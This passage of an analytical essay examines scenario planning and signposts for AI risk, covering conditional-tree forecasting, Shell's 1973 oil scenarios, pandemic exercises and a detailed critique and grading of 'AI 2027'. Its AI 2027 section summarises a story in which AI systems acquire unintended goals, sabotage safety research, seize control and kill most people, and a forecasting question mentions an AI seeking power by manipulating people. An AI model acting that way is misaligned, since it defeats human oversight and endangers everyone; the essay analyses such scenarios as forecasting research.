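Only three of the 63 papers that Artner and colleagues read included a set of indicators. In one of the samples, most of the papers with scenarios gave readers no concrete way to tell which scenario was becoming more likely. Another paper's main conclusion was a tautology, so no event could have disproved it. An agency's training manual is therefore weak evidence of what its analysts do.

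These results are a reason to distrust scoring rules that leave out the starting probability, but not to give up the two lists, since the trial found that people can be taught to think about diagnosticity in half a day. The ministry can use the lists to choose its signposts and Bayes' rule to interpret them.

### Ranking questions by what the answers would change

Officials can estimate what a signpost is worth for one purchase, but it is harder to say which events matter most for AI risk as a whole. To try to measure this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They then named events that they considered at least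 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate.

The answers form a *conditional tree*, a diagram showing how each event would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome. For instance, someone might put the probability at 4%, raise it to 10% if a certain event happened by 2030, and raise it to 25% if a worse one followed by 2050.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average. An event scores highly only if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecaster's mind. The police finding a written plan would score poorly too,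 for the same reason as before.

The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This isn't entirely surprising, since popular questions tend to be about events that interest people for their own sake.

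Answering even the best questions would remove little of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. Knowing the answer would reduce their uncertainty by an average of 6.3%. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

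The measure ignores whether the answer arrives in time to act on and whether anybody would act differently because of it. Mass deaths, for example, would be a poor signpost for a government that wanted to prevent them, because they would come too late. In the hospital example, the rehearsal changes the probability of an outage by the same amount whether or not the ministry has a decision that depends on it. A ministry could take candidates from the institute's list and then calculate what each would be worth for its own decision.

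The scores are rough. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there were few participants and that some forecasts were snap judgements about remote possibilities. The scores also record how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually will. The researchers plan to check this when the first answers come in around 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction and four of the most informative earlier events. For each event, people estimate how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

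The choice of signposts also depends on whose mind they are supposed to change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group would learn most from questions about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. But one question about dangerous capabilities could change both groups' views. The sceptics would become more worried if AI systems showed these capabilities, and the worried group would become less so if years of progress went by without them. If the officials at the ministry disagree about the attack, they should look for signposts like this and get both sides to accept them beforehand.

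### The Metaculus and Future of Life Institute indicators

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop for about 20 experts and professional forecasters. The organisers had written four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advances, how many developers lead the field, and whether companies and countries cooperate. The experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and kept the 20 or so most important. The organisers then turned these into forecasting questions.

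Starting from several scenarios is useful because it encourages people to look for events that distinguish one future from another. But an important event may not help much in telling the scenarios apart. A huge increase in AI spending, for example, might drive all four. Only five or six people answered each Metaculus question on average, and Metaculus warns against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

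The workshop defined some terms precisely. For example, it counted a developer as at the forefront if its training run used computing power within a factor of ten of the run that first produced transformative AI. Participants put the chance of more than ten such developers in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policies towards computer hardware. A question like this can help a government choose a policy, even if the answer does little to show which scenario is coming true.

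One group's story also shows how soon events can contradict a scenario. In the story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the public outcry leads to an international treaty that limits the training of new models. China is at least five years behind throughout and has no model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 when the pause begins. It signs the treaty in return for access to the AI chip supply. In reality, Chinese companies overtook GPT-4 within about two years of the workshop, and by late 2026 their best models were only months behind the best American ones.

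China's progress doesn't rule out a treaty, but it weakens the story's account of why China would accept one. With a dated signpost, such as a Chinese model matching GPT-4 on a few named tests before 2026, readers would have known to revise the story well before the year of the blackmail.

### How signposts fail

People often choose signposts that would also appear under rival scenarios. Nearly all writers of catastrophic and hopeful scenarios expect AI models to keep improving, for example, so each new model can seem to confirm both kinds of scenario. One way to catch this mistake is to show the list of signposts to somebody who thinks the scenario is wrong and ask which events they expect anyway.

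Test scores make precise signposts that are easy to look up, but a test stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. Suppose the officials had picked a score of 90% on a standard hacking test. If several models passed 95% within months, the signpost would have appeared, but the officials still wouldn't know whether a gang could organise an attack on several regions, and they couldn't use the test to measure further progress.

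One of the conditional-tree questions may already have this problem in part. The question is whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI system that can answer hard questions in many subjects, program well and pass tests of whether it is aligned with human intentions. Models in 2026 do well enough at questions and programming that the answer now depends almost entirely on the alignment tests. Officials who use a test as a signpost can reduce this risk by choosing a harder replacement in advance. Something that criminals do outside the laboratory is often a better signpost.

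People may be tempted to reinterpret even a clear threshold when events come close to meeting it. If criminals lock the computers of two hospital groups in one week and a third group nine days later, an official who wants the recovery service will say that this is close enough, and one who doesn't will point to the wording. The signpost has not appeared, but the near miss is still evidence, so the officials should make a separate estimate of how likely it would be with and without a coming attack. Writers who grade their own scenarios afterwards, as the AI Futures Project has done with *AI 2027*, face the same temptation wherever the original wording was loose.

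A threshold can also shift even if its wording stays the same. The 2023 workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from at least one senior official in the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China. Officials comment on AI far more readily now than in 2023, so a smaller disaster would qualify. Deaths or repair costs would have been a steadier measure.

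A well-worded question can still be uninformative. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would by 2029 pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. They wrote detailed rules for the test. Yet the superforecasters in the conditional-trees project thought that the result would remove only 0.27% of their uncertainty about extinction.

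An intelligent opponent can also interfere with signposts. If the ministry published its list, the criminals could skip the rehearsal, and the officials would be wrongly reassured by a year without one. Keeping the list secret avoids this but makes it easier for the officials to change it unnoticed, so they could give a sealed copy to an auditor. They should also prefer signposts based on steps the criminals can't easily skip, such as finding a way into software that many hospitals share.

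If the ministry sees the signpost and warns the hospitals, and the gang then gives up, the absence of an attack will look like proof that the scenario was wrong. The officials can partly guard against this by checking what happened in countries where the same signpost appeared but officials did nothing.

For many AI scenarios, the most useful evidence is inside companies. One question from the conditional-trees project is whether, by 2050, a developer will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI that has tried to gain power, for example by taking control of financial accounts or manipulating people. The developer might be the only one who knows that this has happened. Outside evaluators don't always solve this problem, because a company can limit what they publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator METR had found most informative about the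 speed of the company's research.

The officials can estimate how much secrecy would reduce a signpost's value. Suppose hospitals and their software suppliers hid half of the incidents that would count towards the rehearsal signpost, so that it appeared 35% of the time if the attack was coming and 5% of the time if it wasn't. Its appearance would still raise the probability of the attack to 27%, but its absence would lower the probability only to 3.5%, and the signpost would be worth £7.9 million instead of £15.8 million. The ministry could therefore justify spending up to £7.9 million on making suppliers report every break-in, for instance as a condition of their contracts.

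## Whether scenario planning changes decisions in business and government

A ministry can choose good signposts, pay to watch for them and still do nothing when one appears. In strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, the consultant Art Kleiner describes a scenario project for an internet service provider at the height of the dot-com boom. Three of its four scenarios were very optimistic. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner couldn't get the managers to give Gruel much attention, which would have meant saving cash and looking for quick revenue. Gruel turned out to be the right scenario, but it didn't change what the managers did, and the company no longer exists.

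### How Shell's planners got managers to act

Shell's planners had the same trouble at first. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack recalls that the company's first full set in 1971 contained four futures. One continued existing trends. In the other three, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Each future was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range, so they would have scored well on most published lists of quality criteria.

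Top managers could do nothing with the scenarios. The managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly risked millions of dollars on exploratory wells, but geological theory and comparable sites helped them judge a well. The scenarios gave them no similar basis for judging the future of the oil market.

The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one by one and asked what they would do in each government's place. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but couldn't usefully spend the money from pumping them quickly, while Indonesia could have spent the money but didn't have the reserves. Since no country had both large reserves and a use for the money, the planners expected producers to hold back supply. In September 1972 they presented a group of scenarios with a disruption around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation.

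Their "three miracles" scenario also showed what business as usual would require: explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of finding enough. If there were five regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all five would be about 0.2%. Managers who expected nothing to change now had to defend each of these assumptions.

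The presentation impressed its audience, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that the team had been trying to produce a good document when it needed to change how managers saw their own business. For 1973, the team compared the coming years to river rapids and told each group of managers what this meant for its work. It told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told those in refining and marketing that their industry was about to become a low-growth one, where rising demand would no longer make up for building a refinery too early.

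Many managers were still reluctant to slow the company's expansion, so the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or 15 years late. The team used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. The hospital regret table likewise measures the regret of having prepared for an attack that never comes.

In a second article that year, Wack warned against offering three scenarios that differ only in degree, such as high, medium and low oil prices, because managers tend to treat the middle one as a forecast.

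In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. By then Shell had informally warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. It had also begun to cut everyday waste, according to strategy+business. Wack adds that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to choose their own responses. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries or not replacing them.

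### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Shell's planners foresaw less than their reputation suggests. Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Strategy+business says the planners warned of prices up to $10, and puts the actual price in 1975 at $13. Jefferson cites the scenario book itself, so the lower figure is probably the one managers had in writing. It was still about three times the price at the time, so a manager who prepared for it would have been right to expect a large increase.

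Other oil companies also saw the danger. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, mentions a study from around 1967 in which BP expected OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, to act to limit supply. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) notes that several oil companies warned governments of shortages. If Shell had an advantage, it was that it did more in response to the warning.

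Historians disagree about how much Wack's scenario work affected Shell's operations. Fosbrook has questioned whether it did, and *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017) argues that scenarios gained their legitimacy through the growing industry of business "thought leadership". Turnbull read Wack's papers and concluded that the work did affect operations. Wack's own account doesn't settle the question. He wrote that the embargo soon convinced any managers who still had doubts, and the redesigned scenarios were only a few months old by then, so nobody can tell how many managers they would have persuaded by themselves.

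The clearest case of a scenario influencing Shell's investments is a failed investment in nuclear power. In an early scenario, coal and nuclear power grew at the expense of oil, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new kind of reactor. Shell's former head of planning later said that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. Shell sold its share back in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Judging scenarios by how many decisions they changed would count this one as a success, even though the decision turned out badly.

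Shell also ignored some of its later scenarios. According to strategy+business, heeding them might have saved the company from several expensive investments and from its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil-storage platform at sea, which caused a public outcry. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that Shell came close to ending its scenario work at least three times.

Vecchiato describes a subtler benefit in Russia. Shell's scenarios missed some important changes there, but they made managers think about gas pipelines and an interventionist government, which helped them notice and respond to what happened. For almost a decade Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting Russian gas. It left in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and wrote off several billion dollars, so whether the scenarios helped Shell depends partly on the period assessed.

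### What experiments have measured

Researchers can't test what would have happened in 1973 without the scenarios, but they can test how scenarios affect people's judgement. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, giving a range in which they expected the true figure to fall. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which suggests that they had become less confident.

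That is probably an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker explains this as one bias counteracting another. People overestimate the odds of a detailed story, which widens a range that was too narrow. The same overestimate does harm when an official needs a single probability to compare with 6.7%. A wider range also isn't necessarily more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to check how often the true figure fell inside it.

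A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite of Schoemaker's result. Psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like world population than students who read none. Schoemaker's business students knew more about their subject, and Schoemaker had no comparison group. Either difference might explain the conflict.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They tested for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an interesting exercise may well feel that they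 decided better.

The most realistic evidence comes from experts making recommendations about real investments. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. In two of them, executives, officials and other specialists considered 15 or 16 possible projects, such as highways and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. They said whether the agency should build each one and how sure they were, first before seeing any scenario, again after working on one the researchers assigned at random, and finally after hearing how the projects fared in all the scenarios.

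At one workshop at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements between the first and last rounds. The scenarios seem to have changed what the experts thought but had little effect on their average confidence, which was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

After a single scenario, the experts' views tended to shift in the direction that scenario suggested. When they changed their minds about a project that their group considered wasteful in its scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all the projects. The comparison is partly circular, because the same experts' votes determined which projects counted as wasteful. But the result should still worry a ministry that gives its officials only one scenario. Officials who read about the hospital attack may come to favour the fallback, and those who read about a pandemic may come to favour antiviral drugs,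 before anybody has asked which threat is more likely.

After one scenario, experts changed 37% of the judgements they had initially been completely certain about, compared with 71% of judgements overall.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. In it, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside. After the experts had considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. In the hospital example, a flexible choice might be a contract that lets the ministry buy the ransom recovery service later at today's price.

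None of the workshops had a comparison group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have produced some of the same changes without any scenarios. Unlike a minister, the experts also didn't have to answer for their recommendations.

Two laboratory studies also found effects on people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants used a computer tool to choose a strategy for managing fisheries. Participants given scenarios explored the options in similar ways to those given forecasts, but more often chose strategies that worked across the full range of uncertainty. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players of a business game had to abandon a previously successful strategy. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch, apparently by making them believe in a new strategy,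 though the effect depended on how well they had been doing.

These studies measured judgements and choices, not how organisations fared afterwards. A 2001 field study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. Even following individual decisions would settle little, because the outcome of a decision may not reflect how well it was reasoned. Researchers would need to compare many similar decisions made with and without scenarios, and organisations rarely make enough of them or publish the results.

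### Crimson Contagion

Shell's planners found governments even harder to persuade than managers. After discussing the coming oil crisis with several governments, Wack's team concluded that they would react only after it had happened. The governments had some reason for caution, because Shell had a stake in their policies. Turnbull argues that it used its scenarios to discourage nationalisation and steer the British government towards freer energy markets. Governments can also fail to act on their own exercises.

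Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. About 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part, along with many local health departments and hospitals.

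A draft report in October 2019 described serious problems. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and the health department lacked the money and clear legal powers to lead the response. States didn't know how to request supplies. American factories couldn't make enough masks, ventilators and other equipment, and cities and states disagreed about when to close schools.

The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came in January 2020, about three months later. The White House later pointed to an order that President Trump had signed in September 2019 to speed up influenza vaccine production. But most of the other problems remained. In March 2020 the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that the health department thought a severe pandemic could require. States bid against one another for equipment, and the federal government moved leadership of the response from the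 health department to its emergency management agency in the middle of the crisis.

Three months was too short to build factories or refill a stockpile, but it was probably long enough to choose a lead agency and give every state the same form for requesting ventilators. The stock of masks was already low because the government had never fully replaced those it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

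In October 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, it had fully implemented only eight of them.

A much smaller exercise in South Korea did lead to preparation. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen infectious-disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family develops an unidentified pneumonia after a trip to China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that they used the exercise to work out how to identify an unknown virus, including a new coronavirus, and that this helped them develop a test when the first real case arrived a month later. The country approved its first commercial test kit in early February.

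The exercise doesn't deserve all the credit. MERS, another coronavirus disease, had killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government had since changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. The specialists were also lucky with their timing and their choice of disease. But the participants were the people who would have to identify a new virus, and they left with a method they could use without asking for money. Fixing most of the problems in Crimson Contagion, by contrast, required agreement between several agencies or funds from Congress.

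### Turning findings into actions

The ministry can reduce the risk of a similar failure by involving the health minister before anyone writes the scenario. In an hour's interview, the planners could find out what the minister fears about the £40 million purchase and what evidence would change the decision. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Shell's later scenarios may have been less brilliant but had far more impact because senior leaders felt more ownership of them. Managers at an American transport company, by contrast, had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were clearly reluctant to present their work formally.

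A minister who helps shape the scenario may steer it away from embarrassing findings, for example about past cuts to hospital security. So the minister should help choose the question, but someone else should decide what goes into the report.

Each finding then needs an owner, a source of money and a date. A finding such as "Hospitals should improve their resilience" has none of these. The table shows how the officials might record four findings from the hospital scenario.

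| Finding | Action | Owner | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff may be able to work on paper. | Run drills on real wards and measure how much of the loss paper charts avert. | Chief nurse | Existing training budget | Before the minister decides on the fallback |
| An attacker could alter the doses on printed drug lists. | Compare each new list with a copy kept off the network. | Chief pharmacist | Included in the £40 million, if the minister buys the fallback | Before any ward uses the lists |
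| Many hospitals share one software supplier. | Get a price for splitting the contracts. | Head of procurement | Staff time | Before the next contract renewal |
| Criminals may rehearse the attack on a few hospitals. | Submit the purchase of the recovery service to the minister. | Director of emergency planning | £40 million held in reserve | Within 30 days of the signpost |

The first action comes before the purchase because the officials were unsure after the war-game how much of the loss the fallback would prevent, and they could find this out through drills for a small fraction of £40 million.

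The last row assigns an action to a signpost in advance, so that officials don't have to look for money and legal authority after the warning arrives. If an agreed plan got the recovery service running in time after every true warning, instead of only half of them, the signpost's value would rise from £5.3 million to £15.8 million. The plan would then be worth £10.5 million, less the cost of keeping the money in reserve. The minister should still be able to refuse the purchase, because the signpost might appear for a reason nobody foresaw, but should have to record the reason for refusing.

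Before the exercise ends, the officials should also schedule reviews, perhaps the first after six months and then one every year. At each review, owners report what they have done, the ministry either funds unfinished actions or formally drops them, and the officials check whether the scenario is still current. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* similarly finds that scenario work succeeds when an organisation builds it into its regular processes.

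The review should also count decisions that stayed the same because of the exercise. If the minister keeps the present arrangements because the drills go badly, the exercise may have saved £40 million. An auditor from outside the emergency-planning team would be a good chair for the review, because the team has a stake in showing that its scenario made a difference.

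## AI 2027 judged against the criteria

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 and has since checked it against events three times. These checks make the scenario easier to judge than most, although the group was checking its own work. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending anything. Readers have still treated it as a threat scenario because nearly everybody dies in one of its two endings.

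### The story, its endings and its models

In the story, AI agents improve gradually during 2025 and 2026, mostly at programming, and start to speed up AI research. By early 2027 they come close to fully automating programming. China, which has fallen well behind, steals the leading American company's model and narrows the gap. Each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, and by December AI far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. The co-author Scott Alexander adds in *Introducing AI 2027* that the American government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, perhaps because of its value in cyberwarfare, and brings the companies under its influence without fully nationalising them.

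Meanwhile, the AIs develop goals their makers didn't intend. Staff at the leading company see signs that its newest model is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to The New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI trains a successor to serve its own goals, spreads through government and industry, and directs the building of robot factories. By 2030 it no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although nobody had time to confirm that it would. People survive, but a few of them may hold most of the power.

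Five supplements cover computing power, the date of the key breakthroughs, the speed of progress after them, the AIs' goals, and security. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the co-author says the team forecast computing power early and used the numbers in the story. The timing models came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the models mainly served to explain dates the writers had already chosen. That is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but readers who see a simulation next to a story could easily assume that the simulation produced the date.

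### Coherence

Up to the committee's vote, the main actors have believable reasons for what they do. The company keeps the government informed because officials would react badly if they later discovered hidden capabilities. Each country lets AI run its factories because the other might do so first.

The scenario is less coherent after 2027. The AI effectively has control by the end of that year but waits until 2030 to kill people. Lifland says it wants to be certain that it could survive without them, but concedes that this may be "a bit of a weird combination", since the AI has to be confident that humans won't retake control but unsure that it can manage alone. Lifland also thinks it less than 50% likely that such an AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources, and says that many co-authors were close to 50%. The killing matters little to readers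 who would regard a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe anyway.

The slowdown ending depends on luck. The writers first tried to write an ending in which people had enough time to be sure their AI was safe, but they couldn't find a believable course of international politics that allowed it. That failure may be more useful to a government than the published ending, because it suggests that a lead of a few months isn't enough and that any longer pause would require diplomacy beforehand.

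The story may also be too predictable. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more startling events, and gives the example of one that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chose the most likely development would never include it, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63%.

### The timelines model and its critics

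*AI 2027* does very well on causal specificity because it states nearly every step from the agents of 2025 to the loss of control. The rest of the plot depends on *superhuman coders*, AIs that do the programming for AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people. The AI Futures Project estimated when they would arrive partly from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time.

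In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model. Its two main forecasters had each given about 40% of their probability to an unusual growth curve. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total:

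4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another reader cut the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026.

The project's main argument for this curve was that an AI able to do month-long tasks needs few new skills to do two-month ones. titotal found this argument weak. The critique also pointed out that the model's ordinary exponential curve, which got another 40% or so of the probability, sped up too, because the model included AI accelerating research whichever curve was right.

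The write-up also differed from the code. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and estimated that AI would match the best humans on them between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation never used this result. The forecasters had entered their own ranges, one ending in November 2026 and the other in January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these ranges and agreed to clarify the text. Lifland also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model.

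A more general problem is that METR had only 11 data points, and very different curves fit them. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend, and their dates for superhuman coders ranged from 2026 to never.

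The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the project while accepting several of these points. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he said the nanosecond result showed that something was wrong, and that the shrinking doubling times should start only once AI can manage tasks of several minutes. But he thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI before a model that meets those standards exists. Publishing an explicit model had also led to detailed corrections, which a vague prediction would not have allowed.

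The AI Futures Project paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland had already revised the model after another critic, Peter Johnson, raised problems, and he revised it again in response to titotal.

Mowshowitz seems right that a flawed explicit model is better than a hidden one. Anyone can now see that the date depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and can change that assumption. But nearly a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and few of them will have read the corrections. titotal advised preferring plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, which is also the aim of robust decision making. Someone can follow that advice and still use the model to see what happens if AI arrives early.

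The step after superhuman coders had even less evidence behind it. To reach superintelligence within a year, AIs would also need *research taste*, the judgment to choose experiments worth running. In the podcast, Lifland said that how fast AIs gain research taste is the most important parameter in a fast takeoff, and that hardly anybody had studied it publicly. Readers in April 2025 therefore had to rely on the writers' judgment. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research.

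### The first two rounds of grading

The scenario also does well on signposts, because many of its predictions have dates and numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

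The result for time horizons depended on which forecast the project compared progress with. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that reached superhuman coders in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the graph that Lifland had disowned. Readers who had relied on the graph would have concluded that AI was progressing a third slower than predicted.

Most of the predictions without numbers seemed on track, such as the prediction that agents would handle shopping or spreadsheets but struggle to find many users. One difference was that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months in the story.

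In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. At 75%, AI would take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027. But the chapter on mid-2026 appeared to be wrong. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them large amounts of computing power. The AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably have heard if this had happened. AI 2027 was about right on how far Chinese models would trail American ones. It predicted six months, and the estimated gap was seven. Security at Anthropic and OpenAI was weaker than in the scenario.

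The Chinese merger may not be essential to the plot. Its main effect is to put a rival close behind the leading company, which makes slowing down look risky. Other American companies already put the leader under that pressure. If they would be enough to keep it from stopping, the scenario could end the same way even if its account of the merger is wrong.

### Testing the grades

The project chose the measurements, interpreted the unclear cases and decided how to average the results. In February, seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gave a mean of 75% of the scenario's pace and a median of 84%, but grouping them by subject first gave between 58% and 66%. An event set two years after publication would happen in about September 2027 at 84% of the pace and September 2028 at 58%. The project preferred the lower figures because it considered computing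 power a less central measure of progress, which at least suggests that it wasn't choosing whichever method made the scenario look most accurate.

The August figures are hard to compare with these because the project had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and its computing-power predictions for late 2025. Dropping the miss would tend to raise the average, but dropping the computing predictions could have lowered it, since most of them had been on pace. Old predictions are weak evidence of the current speed of progress, but the estimate rose partly because the list changed, and readers would have to work through the project's spreadsheets to find out how much of the rise this explains.

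Some of the predictions were also worded ambiguously. The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI models in ordinary use would no longer behave as alarmingly as some did in 2023 and 2024. xAI's chatbot Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler", but a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and the project couldn't decide how far that exception applied. In August the project called its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, then questioned whether it should have chosen a better measure.

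Some readers have checked the scenario themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario was published, found that an AI had scored higher on a test of computer use than the scenario projected for August 2025, but not until 3 October. A full grading by somebody with no stake in the scenario would be more useful than another round of grading by its writers.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 other people made predictions for 2025. Many of them were fairly new to professional work on AI. The AI Futures Project collaborated on the review, so it isn't fully independent either.

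| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, a test of computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
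| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, so two of the scenario's errors were common among people who follow AI closely. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, although it predicted only OpenAI's.

About half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of forecasters who expected it later. Results for 2025 therefore do little to show whether the claim in the scenario's title is right. The AI Futures Project itself guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

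### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better signpost would be how much AI is speeding up its own development, because the intelligence explosion can't happen without that speedup. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure it. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

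Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7). They estimated that this speed-up put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

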